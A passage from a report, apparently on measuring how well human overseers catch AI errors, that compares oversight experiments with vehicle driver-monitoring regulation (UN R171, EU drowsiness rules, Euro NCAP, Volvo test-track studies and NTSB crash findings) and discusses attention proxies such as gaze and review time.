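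Independent information is the most likely reason. The caseworkers in Wildeman's study complained that risk scores lacked context, which implies that they had some context of their own. A caseworker who knows a fact that the score leaves out has a specific reason to think the score is wrong. The heart-sound participants heard every recording and could also judge for themselves, but the AI was interpreting the same sound, and they had no way to tell who was right when they disagreed with it. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly.

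How an AI presents its help may matter for the same reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate where the model was wrong. Neither study found an overall advantage for the methods they tried. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

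A reviewer can also list what the output should contain before reading it. This might have helped with the ketoacidosis message, where the error was an omission. The evidence comes from AI checkers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they looked for facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. The best ordinary checker did barely better than chance, flagging 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. A checker that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each in the note flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. Whether doctors would gain as much is untested.

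Seeing a failure seems to make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the decline may be much less steep than it looks. The result still suggests that one warning at the start of a shift would not keep reviewers alert until the end.

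The coding participants who found defects took longer, but this is weak evidence that the extra time explains their success. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people spent did not consistently make them more accurate. Extra time probably helps people who know what to look for, and anyone would miss errors if given too little time.

The experiments provide the least evidence about overseers' authority to override the AI, because every participant was free to change its answer. They cannot show how much worse overseers become at catching errors when a manager discourages overrides, as happened to the Polish job advisers.

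### Detection rates compared

The table leaves out the hiring and grading experiments, which measured the direction of people's choices and the size of their corrections.

| Study | Overseers | What they checked | Share of outputs that were wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | The human in each of three experiments | The work of AI agents | Unknown | 12%, 12% and 26% |
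| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | Online participants, at least three per question | Questions relevant to AI safety | 35% | 21% with AI help; 37% right without it |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | Online participants, at least three per question | The same questions | 37% | 22% with AI help; 36% right without it |
| Biro and colleagues, as reported by PcMED Project | 20 primary care doctors | Draft replies to patients | 22% | About 33% |
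| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python programmers | Code from an AI agent | 67%, half of it with silent defects | 39% of silent defects |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students | Heart sounds, last ten recordings | 100% | 58% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking professions. The doctors who judged heart sounds caught a larger share of errors than the doctors who checked messages, but random guessing between "normal" and "abnormal" would have caught half, whereas guessing would not help a doctor find a wrong vaccination date in a message. The difficulty of the errors matters just as much, as the range from 8% to 75% among the coding tasks shows. Biro's study used only four faulty drafts, so a different choice of errors could have given its doctors a much higher or lower rate.

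Errors were also far more common in these tests than in most real work. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect system leaves few errors to study. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so overseers could catch a smaller share of them in ordinary work. On the other hand, one coding participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, and a doctor with a real patient might take more care.

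The researchers also counted success differently. Dissanayake and colleagues required participants to fix the defect, so four who recognised it but did not fix it got no credit. Shi and colleagues scored each group's most common answer, which can exaggerate how poorly or how well individuals do. If three people each have an independent 40% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and if the chance is 80%, the majority is right 90% of the time. Early in Shi and colleagues' analysis, one group without AI help had about seven answers per question, while the groups with help had about three. The extra answers alone made people without help look better, until the researchers removed them.

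Most of the samples are small. People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 51%. The interval should be somewhat wider because each person contributed two tasks, and it accounts only for chance variation, not for the effect of choosing different defects.

Experts may not agree on what the errors are. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators each judged the same 50 presumed errors by clinical AI systems. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe. A detection rate for decisions like these would depend heavily on who decided which ones were errors.

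## How vehicle regulators test driver monitoring

In the EU and many other places, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until a government authority certifies that it meets the safety rules. To get this type approval, the maker hands over technical documents and a representative vehicle. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it (a "technical service"), examines both. If the model passes, every car of that type carries a circled E with a number for the approving country, such as 4 for the Netherlands. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation then accept the approval without repeating the tests.

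To assess driver monitoring, vehicle regulators mainly test the device that watches the driver. Anyone with a licence might drive the car, so regulators could not test all of its overseers beforehand. They can test whether the car detects that a driver has stopped paying attention, and how soon it reacts.

### From the first warning to a stopped car

The main rules for Level 2 driver assistance are in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. The regulation assumes that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, so it requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It also prohibits the assistance from switching on unless the car can do this.

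A driver counts as looking away when their gaze leaves every area that matters for driving at that moment. The maker defines those areas, but the instrument panel cannot be one of them. If the driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond by these deadlines:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shown an eyes-on request, normally with a sound or vibration as well |
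| 8 seconds | Escalated the request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Issued a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun to respond as if the driver were unavailable, by bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 100 km/h, the car travels about 140 metres before the first deadline and 500 metres before the last. A manufacturer may issue warnings earlier or go directly to a stronger one.

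The schedule for hands-off warnings is slower. The car must warn the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver's hands stay off, it must escalate the warning within another 10 seconds and begin the safe stop within 10 more.

An eyes-on request ends when the driver looks back at the road. The driver must look for long enough to suit the situation, but the regulation specifies only a minimum of 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away, but they can decide how it works. Drivers who let the car reach the safe-stop stage more than once lose the assistance until they restart the car.

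These rules deal with physical signs of inattention. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task, and even an attentive driver may miss an error.

### What the maker must show and the authority must check

The maker must explain how the monitoring works, when each warning comes and how the design discourages misuse. It must also submit "evidence of effectiveness" for the monitoring and the warnings. This is close to a duty to prove effectiveness, but the regulation does not specify how many drivers the maker must test or what share of lapses the car must detect. A car that misses any of the deadlines during the assessment does not comply.

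Another part of the file covers conditions beyond the assistance system's limits, such as roadworks or bad weather. The car cannot detect some of these conditions, and the maker must justify why this does not make it unsafe. The driver's oversight matters most in these cases, because the car will not warn that the system has reached its limits.

The authority does not have to take the documents on trust. Annex 3 of the regulation requires it to carry out two kinds of check itself:

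- Under paragraph 4.3, it runs a number of scenarios to verify that the monitoring and warnings perform effectively.
- Under paragraph 4.4, it runs scenarios that are critical for whether a driver can keep control when the system reaches a limit, for example when an object is hard to detect or a collision threatens.

The checks under paragraph 4.4 come closest to testing whether a person can correct the machine's error. But the regulation doesn't specify how many scenarios or drivers to test, or what share of drivers must succeed. A skilled test driver who expects the problem could make a difficult situation look manageable.

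Annex 4 describes physical tests that the authority must perform or witness. Some involve the driver warnings, but the most detailed ones measure how the car behaves, for instance as it approaches a stationary vehicle or as a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Testers must keep driver input from affecting the outcome and may not correct the steering. They run each basic test at least twice and repeat it once if one run fails, so a car can pass with two successes out of three. To count as having a declared capability, the car must also show the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The regulation sets no numerical pass mark for the driver who has to step in when the car fails.

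After approval, the maker must tell the authority as soon as practical about any crash it learns of that injured someone or set off the airbags while the system was on or had been on within the previous 5 seconds. At least once a year it must also report:

- known crashes of this kind;
- how many vehicles have the system and how far they have driven with it active;
- how often the car had to respond as if the driver were unavailable;
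- how often the system switched itself off, and why;
- the share of distance driven with the speed set above the limit the system had detected.

The third figure would let an authority compare how often drivers of different models ignore every warning. A high rate, though, could mean either that drivers are less attentive or that the monitor catches more inattentive drivers. The required list omits the number of eyes-on requests, how quickly drivers obeyed them, and lapses that the monitor missed.

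The maker must report every modification of the approved type to the authority, which may extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. The authority may, but does not have to, withdraw approval if the system no longer meets the validation requirements, which include monitoring after sale, or if newly built cars do not match the approved type. Recalls cover repairs to cars already on the road.

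### The pass mark for drowsiness warnings

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the clearest statistical pass mark, for a simpler device that warns drowsy drivers in vehicles designed to go faster than 70 km/h. The device typically infers drowsiness from changes in driving, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. It must warn the driver by level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, at which a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake.

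No machine can imitate a drowsy driver well enough for a full test, so the maker must use human participants:

1. It recruits at least ten people who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers. Each must have at least one drowsy episode that the system either catches or misses.
2. They learn the scale and then drive in a simulator or on a real road. A real road requires a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals.
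3. They rate their sleepiness about every 5 minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warnings, which might otherwise wake the driver up before the next rating.
4. The maker counts a warning as a catch if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. It counts a miss if the driver reaches 8 without a warning, unless the next rating falls back below 8.
5. It calculates the share of episodes caught for each participant and averages these shares. The regulation calls the result "sensitivity", which here means a detection rate and not d′.

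Several rules make it harder for a maker to choose flattering results. None of the minimum ten participants may have helped develop the system. Developers can be extra participants, but then the system must pass both with and without their results. The maker may not leave out anyone who had a valid catch or miss. It may discard data only before the statistical analysis, and only because of an error in the procedure, unreliable ratings or too little data. It must document what it discarded and why.

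The system passes if it meets either of two criteria:

- the average sensitivity is above 40%;
- the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%.

On an open road, the marks fall by 5 and 2.5 percentage points. They rise by the same amounts if the ratings are more than 15 minutes apart.

Suppose ten drivers in a simulator have one drowsy episode each and the system catches five. Its sensitivity is 100% for five drivers and 0% for the other five, so the average is 50% and it passes. If it catches only four, the average is 40% and it fails, because the average must be above 40%. In a test on an open road, catching four would be enough to pass.

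With so few episodes, luck has a large effect. The table gives the chance that systems of different quality would pass this ten-episode test on their average:

| Share of episodes the system catches in the long run | Chance of passing in a simulator | Chance of passing on an open road |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 12% |
| 30% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 37% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 83% |

To show with 95% confidence that a system catches more than 40% of episodes, a maker would need eight catches out of ten. A maker can also test more drivers than the minimum, which would make the result more reliable.

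Averaging by driver can hide failures too. If five drivers have one episode each, all caught, and five others have four each, all missed, the average is still 50%, although the system caught only 5 of the 25 episodes. The European Commission prefers the second criterion because it is supposed to ensure that the system works for nearly everyone. The Commission explains this criterion as requiring that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. But a maker can still rely on the average instead.

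The scoring also counts a warning at level 7 as a catch but doesn't count the lack of one as a miss. Suppose 20 drivers reach level 7 and the system warns five of them. Of the other 15, six go on to level 8 without a warning and nine never reach it. The score excludes those nine, so it is 5 out of 11, or 45%, even though the system warned only a quarter of the sleepy drivers. Rewarding an early warning makes sense, but the score then overstates how many sleepy drivers get one.

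The biggest gap is that the acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms, although the regulation defines them. A device that sounded every 5 minutes would score 100%. A separate clause requires makers to design the system to avoid or minimise errors in real driving. A technical service could object to such a device on that ground, but it would have no numerical limit to apply. Drivers are allowed to turn the warnings off until they next start the car, and constant false alarms would give them a good reason to.

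The Commission set a pass mark that it considered realistic and attainable with immature technology, rather than one based on harm, although it estimates that fatigue contributes to 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. This approach gets warnings into cars sooner, and a system that misses 60% of episodes of fatigue is still better than none, provided that the driver does not rely on it. The same reasoning does not apply to an organisation that relies on human review to make an AI system acceptable.

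The technical service checks the maker's report against the rules and looks for statistical anomalies in the participants' data. It may examine the full raw data from drives of its choice, including data the maker excluded, and re-run parts of the analysis. It must also run its own test, using a procedure the maker supplies. The device passes if it gives one warning, and the service may repeat a failed test up to twice. The test therefore confirms that the device works but provides almost no evidence of how often it does.

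Other countries are adopting the same approach. In 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted 35 to 0 to adopt UN Regulation No. 182, which draws on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

### Distraction warnings and Euro NCAP's dossier

Drowsiness is hard to test because nobody can become sleepy on cue. Distraction is easier, since a tester can look at the glovebox and time the warning. The EU regulates distraction warnings separately, in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590. These systems must detect when a driver's eyes are off the driving task for too long, so they generally need a camera or another sensor in the cabin. All new cars sold in the EU have needed a distraction warning system since July 2026, as Shu reported in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026). A UN version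 came before the World Forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings for consumers, asks for more detailed figures than the drowsiness rule. It has no power to keep a car off the market, but makers want its points. At least two months before testing, the maker must send it a dossier on the driver monitoring. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), in use since January 2026, has spaces for both detection rates and false alerts, filled in with indicative values:

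| Driver's state | Share detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
| One long look at a mirror or the instruments, moving only the eyes | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Repeated short glances, or phone use | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

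The guidance states that these are not pass criteria. Makers measure detection with scripted behaviour and false alerts with recordings of ordinary driving. Euro NCAP suggests 60 to 200 hours of recordings in total. Sixty hours without a false distraction alert would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 20 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alert, so the suggested recordings cannot support the strictest figures in the table.

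Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) also requires the monitoring to work for drivers aged from about 16 to 80, with all skin types and a range of heights and eye openings, and for drivers in face masks. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop it from working, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds. Euro NCAP's earlier *Driver Status Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2022) offered manufacturers a format for reporting the spread of detection rates between subjects as well as the average. The current template has only the average.

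Euro NCAP's laboratories then check a sample of the maker's claims. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires them to test at least half of the places that the maker says the system can detect a driver looking at, excluding driving-related ones such as mirrors. Euro NCAP chooses the places at random. The test driver also wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of sunglasses. For a long look away, the maker declares a warning time of 3 to 4 seconds, and the measured time must be within 0.2 seconds of that.

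Random selection prevents a maker from preparing only for known tests. A few scripted glances by a test driver can expose a false claim but cannot confirm an 80% detection rate across the population, so Euro NCAP still depends on the maker's data for that figure.

Euro NCAP also runs a road test for false alarms, in which the test driver notes irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while the driver is looking at the road. If these warnings seriously affect whether drivers will accept the system, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for driver monitoring. This decision relies on judgement rather than a numerical limit, but the drowsiness rule has no equivalent test.

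### China and Norway ask for evidence

UN Regulation No. 171 has changed quickly. Its original version contained placeholders for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The later 02 series of amendments covers such manoeuvres both away from highways and when the car does not ask for hands on the wheel. It also strengthens the monitoring of inattentive drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), which reproduces the record of the negotiations.

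In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) discussed the draft. China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. China was preparing its own national standard, and its representative also asked whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys, or collected feedback on safety, before the amendments were adopted. Norway's representative raised a similar question.

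The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase of its work added new uses for the systems and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier versions. GRVA's chair said the regulation, like all the group's regulations, was expected to improve safety, and the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

The task force chair's answer explains why the amendments were written, but it does not show that the earlier versions were safe. The record does not mention either chair citing results, possibly because the regulation had been in force for only 16 months and few cars may have had time to produce useful data. That would also have been a reason to delay the amendments. If the car starts more manoeuvres and the driver's hands are off the wheel, the driver has less to do and gaze monitoring becomes more important, so data on how well it had worked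 would have been directly relevant.

Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, in which the driver may stop supervising. GRVA adopted the draft at the same meeting. The administrative committee for UN vehicle regulations approved it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

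Norway asked about safety benefits again in May 2026, over a proposal to define "highway-like" roads. The task force asked for feedback on how the existing rules had worked in practice and paused its activities until it received input and concrete proposals (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). The World Forum has also adopted guidance for authorities on sharing incident information through a common database, by 41 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2025). The yearly reports could provide some of the missing evidence, but the original regulation only requires makers to send them to the approval authority. It does not require anyone to publish them or to review them before the rules are relaxed.

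### What could work for other overseers

The rules on data would need the least adaptation because none of them depends on the overseer being a driver. An immigration department testing its officers with planted errors could exclude from the minimum sample anyone who had built the AI system or written the test. It would count every officer who had received a valid planted error, record each exclusion before calculating the results, and give an outside examiner the raw records.

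Euro NCAP's random checks would also transfer well. The department would declare which kinds of error its officers can catch, such as invented jobs, wrong dates or missing documents. A regulator would then choose half of these kinds at random and test them with its own cases. It could send the cases to many officers and calculate a detection rate, which a few glances by a test driver can't provide. If the department had to report modifications, as is required for cars, the regulator would know when to update its cases.

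Under two other rules, a Level 2 system may not switch on if it cannot monitor the driver, and a driver who repeatedly ignores its warnings cannot use it for the rest of the journey. A department could similarly stop sending AI summaries to a team whose testing programme had lapsed, or to an officer who kept approving long files within seconds. However, approval time is a much weaker sign of attention than gaze, so the department would have to check that officers who triggered the rule missed more planted errors than other officers.

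Tests of AI oversight should not copy the drowsiness rule's 40% mark or its failure to address false alarms. They also should not test only the monitor, because a department knows who its overseers are and can test them directly.

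## What an attentive driver can still miss

Driver monitoring is useful only if drivers who watch the road usually notice the car's errors and correct them in time. The approval rules include no figure for how often they do. In test-track studies, a substantial minority of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

The main experiments come from the carmaker Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses two of those experiments, with 76 drivers.

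Each participant supervised a car that followed another for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and had given examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Participants who kept looking away received reminders. At the end of the drive, an obstacle lay ahead, either a dummy car or a garbage bag:

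- About 11 seconds before reaching it, the car came over a crest and the driver could see it.
- At about 8 seconds, the car in front hid it again.
- At about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed it.

The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, although 75 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. The other 72% corrected the car in time (95% confidence interval about 61% to 81%), and the approval rules lack a figure of this kind.

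| Drivers | Number | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Required to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Free to take their hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Faced a stationary car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Faced a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate. The groups were small, so the requirement could have lowered the rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. The requirement may also help more with other errors. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a silent drift out of the lane.

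The drivers seem to have crashed more because they expected the car to act than because they failed to see the danger. Of the 21 who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. None braked, and about half never steered. But the researchers asked about trust only after the drive, when participants knew whether they had crashed, and this may have affected their answers.

The Volvo results do not show how many of these drivers would have crashed without assistance. A German study by Wiggerich, *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, made that comparison in a similar scenario at 60 km/h, with 39 people who had never used such systems. Three of the 20 who used Tesla's Autopilot hit the target, and none of the 19 who drove the same model themselves did. That difference could be due to chance. The near misses are stronger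 evidence, because half the Autopilot drivers came within a second of a collision and none of the manual drivers did.

Wiggerich, who works at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, proposes this as a test of the driver and the system together, whatever kind of monitor the car has. A car passes only if it meets all three criteria:

- Every participant avoids the target.
- The average shortest time to a collision is more than one second.
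- An observer rates no participant's reaction as dangerous.

Autopilot passed only on the average, which was 1.26 seconds, although half of the drivers had less than a second to spare. If all 20 people in a test avoid the target, the result shows with 95% confidence that more than 85% of similar drivers would. Nearly 15% could still fail to avoid it, which is a lenient standard for a mistake that can kill. The criteria also set no limit on unnecessary interventions, although a needless touch of the brake usually does far less harm than a missed obstacle.

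Simulator studies have found similar problems. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using assistance took their first relevant action later, and with less time left before a collision, than when driving manually. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of the participants controlled the situation safely when the simulated car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend, even though the researchers kept reminding them of other traffic.

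### What crash investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot require them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise and reviews the board's earlier investigations of Tesla's Autopilot.

In all the earlier investigations, the NTSB found that drivers had relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention. In Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. Autopilot judged drivers' engagement by the force they applied to the steering wheel. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, and had detected force on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB criticised this method and the lack of any standard for driver monitoring.

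BlueCruise has a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head, which the board considers an improvement, but it did not prevent either crash. In both, a car ahead swerved around a stationary vehicle moments before the Ford hit it, much as the lead car had done on the test tracks.

In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Each glance at the road reset the monitor's timer, so the system counted him as attentive. BlueCruise gave its first warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, the same limit as in UN Regulation No. 171. Euro NCAP also expects a warning when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second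 look at the road resets that count. The driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor that met this requirement might have warned him again. But he had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he still went back to the screen.

In Philadelphia the following month, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The monitor had classed the Ford's driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. She was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, which she seems to have held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone there. The monitor consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

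In 2020 the board had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them compulsory. In 2025 the board also made a recommendation on monitoring in heavy vehicles. NHTSA has continued its research but has not set a standard for cars. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced its 2020 requests with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers early enough to keep their glances away short. The board asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

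These changes address real faults, but they would not have produced a warning in the last seconds of the Volvo experiment, when the drivers were looking at the obstacle. The board itself considers designing the assistance to keep drivers involved a stronger approach. For example, a car can share the steering with the driver and hold its lane less precisely, which discourages the driver from relying on it completely.

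### Whether monitoring reduces crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates how well cars guard against inattentive use of partial automation. In March 2024 it rated 14 systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The institute reported in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that no system did well in every category, though at least one did well in each. The institute tested the two Tesla systems with software from before the December 2023 recall.

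These ratings depend on the same assumption as the approval rules. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* requires the system to ensure that drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. A good rating therefore shows that a car monitors its driver closely, but not how often drivers catch the car's errors.

Warnings can also become routine. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using a system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Other studies the NTSB cites found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when the assistance is on, and considerably more with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. In an IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving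 ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

Crash records do not show a benefit from partial automation. According to the NTSB, an IIHS study found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation had no lower crash rates than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2022) had already found no clear benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring. In *Partial automation safeguards*, the IIHS still says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. By contrast, Waymo's cars, which have no supervising driver, had 68% lower crash rates than human drivers in research the IIHS published in July 2026. Those cars use different technology, so the figure does not show that partially automated cars would be safer without a supervising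 driver.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of monitoring, which would require crash rates for the same assistance system with and without a particular monitor. The Nissan and BMW cars also date from 2013 to 2019, so they are poor evidence about the latest cameras.

American crash reports can't yet show which driver monitor works best, because the totals reflect differences in reporting more than differences between monitors. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but many manufacturers may not learn of them. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. European authorities keep their reports confidential, so independent researchers can't see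 them (Avenoso, 2026, *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*).

In May 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented the UN task force with a study of how well driver monitoring works. In July it presented results on how well people can control these cars and how they react, according to the list of UN documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Measuring reactions comes closer to measuring detection than timing a warning does. The amendments that the UN working party adopted in January 2026 nevertheless rely on visual engagement as a main safeguard. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness to act.

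NatCen's *Evidence review exploring human factors advanced driver assistance systems*, a British review of 59 studies, found that drivers were less attentive and aware with Level 2 systems than when driving manually. The full report, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on this older research for the newer systems that the UN rules allow.

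### Gaze, time and clicks are proxies

Gaze is a proxy for something harder to measure. In an office, the equivalents are the time a reviewer spends on a case and the number of pages or buttons they click. These measures are better evidence that oversight has failed than that it has worked. A driver who never looks at the road cannot see an obstacle, but one who looks may still expect the car to brake. An officer who approves a long file in five seconds cannot have checked it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may be reading the wrong page. In the experiments with doctors and programmers, many people edited a draft or ran tests and still left the error in.

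An organisation should show that a proxy predicts detection before treating it as evidence of detection. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, tried this using the Volvo drivers' glances during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues report that drivers had a higher risk of crashing if they paid little visual attention to the road ahead, responded slowly to reminders, or kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. A monitor that only rewarded staring ahead could therefore encourage the concentrated gaze linked to crashes.

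About 70% of the drivers who crashed, or 15 of the 21, had paid little attention to the road ahead. That figure alone does not show how useful the sign is, because it leaves out the 55 who avoided the obstacle. Two imaginary cases show why this matters:

| Inattentive drivers among the 55 who avoided the obstacle | Crash rate among inattentive drivers | Crash rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
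| 39 | 15 of 54 (28%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| 11 | 15 of 26 (58%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

The sign would be worthless in the first case and very useful in the second. Even a useful sign needs testing on new drivers, because a pattern found in one group may be partly coincidence.

Supporters of driver monitoring can reasonably reply that a camera can check a driver's gaze throughout every journey, but nobody can continuously measure how well the driver catches errors that hardly ever happen. The Volvo researchers needed 38 hours of driving to get one result from each of 76 people, and a driver who has just met one surprise obstacle will expect another. A proxy such as gaze also lets the car act before an error does harm, whereas a missed error shows up only afterwards.

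This is a strong reason to keep monitoring gaze, but it does not show that gaze predicts detection. Researchers can test that separately on a sample of drivers, and repeat the tests when the assistance changes. In the *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* by TRL, a British transport research organisation, stakeholders reported no industry consensus on how to test and validate the monitors that fleets add to their vehicles.

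An office can check its proxies more easily because it can plant errors in ordinary work. An immigration department that wants to use working speed as a warning sign should measure each officer's speed on the files just before the planted error, as Tivesten and colleagues did with glances. Time spent on the file containing the error would be misleading, because an officer who finds the error needs extra time to report it.

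Suppose officers catch 50% of 200 planted errors that arrive after fast work and 65% of 200 that arrive after slower work. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25, or somewhat wider if the same officers contribute many results. Speed would then be a reasonable trigger for a closer check. With only 20 errors in each group, the interval would run from −15 to 45, too wide for the department to tell whether speed matters. Even in the larger test, officers missed 35% of the errors after slower work, so a rule against fast work could not replace the test.

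A proxy can also stop working once people know about it. According to the NTSB, the IIHS checks whether drivers can defeat a car's attention monitoring by attaching a weight to the steering wheel. An officer whose manager tracks how long each file is open can leave one open over lunch. The department therefore has to keep checking the proxy against whether officers catch planted errors for as long as the proxy is in use.

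### How an office differs from a car

The 28% crash rate is not an estimate of how many errors a caseworker would miss, because the Volvo drivers had only about three seconds to respond after the obstacle reappeared. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that drivers who have lost track of their surroundings need time to recover, and a sudden failure may not leave them enough. A caseworker can stop and reread the file, unless the workload makes that impossible.

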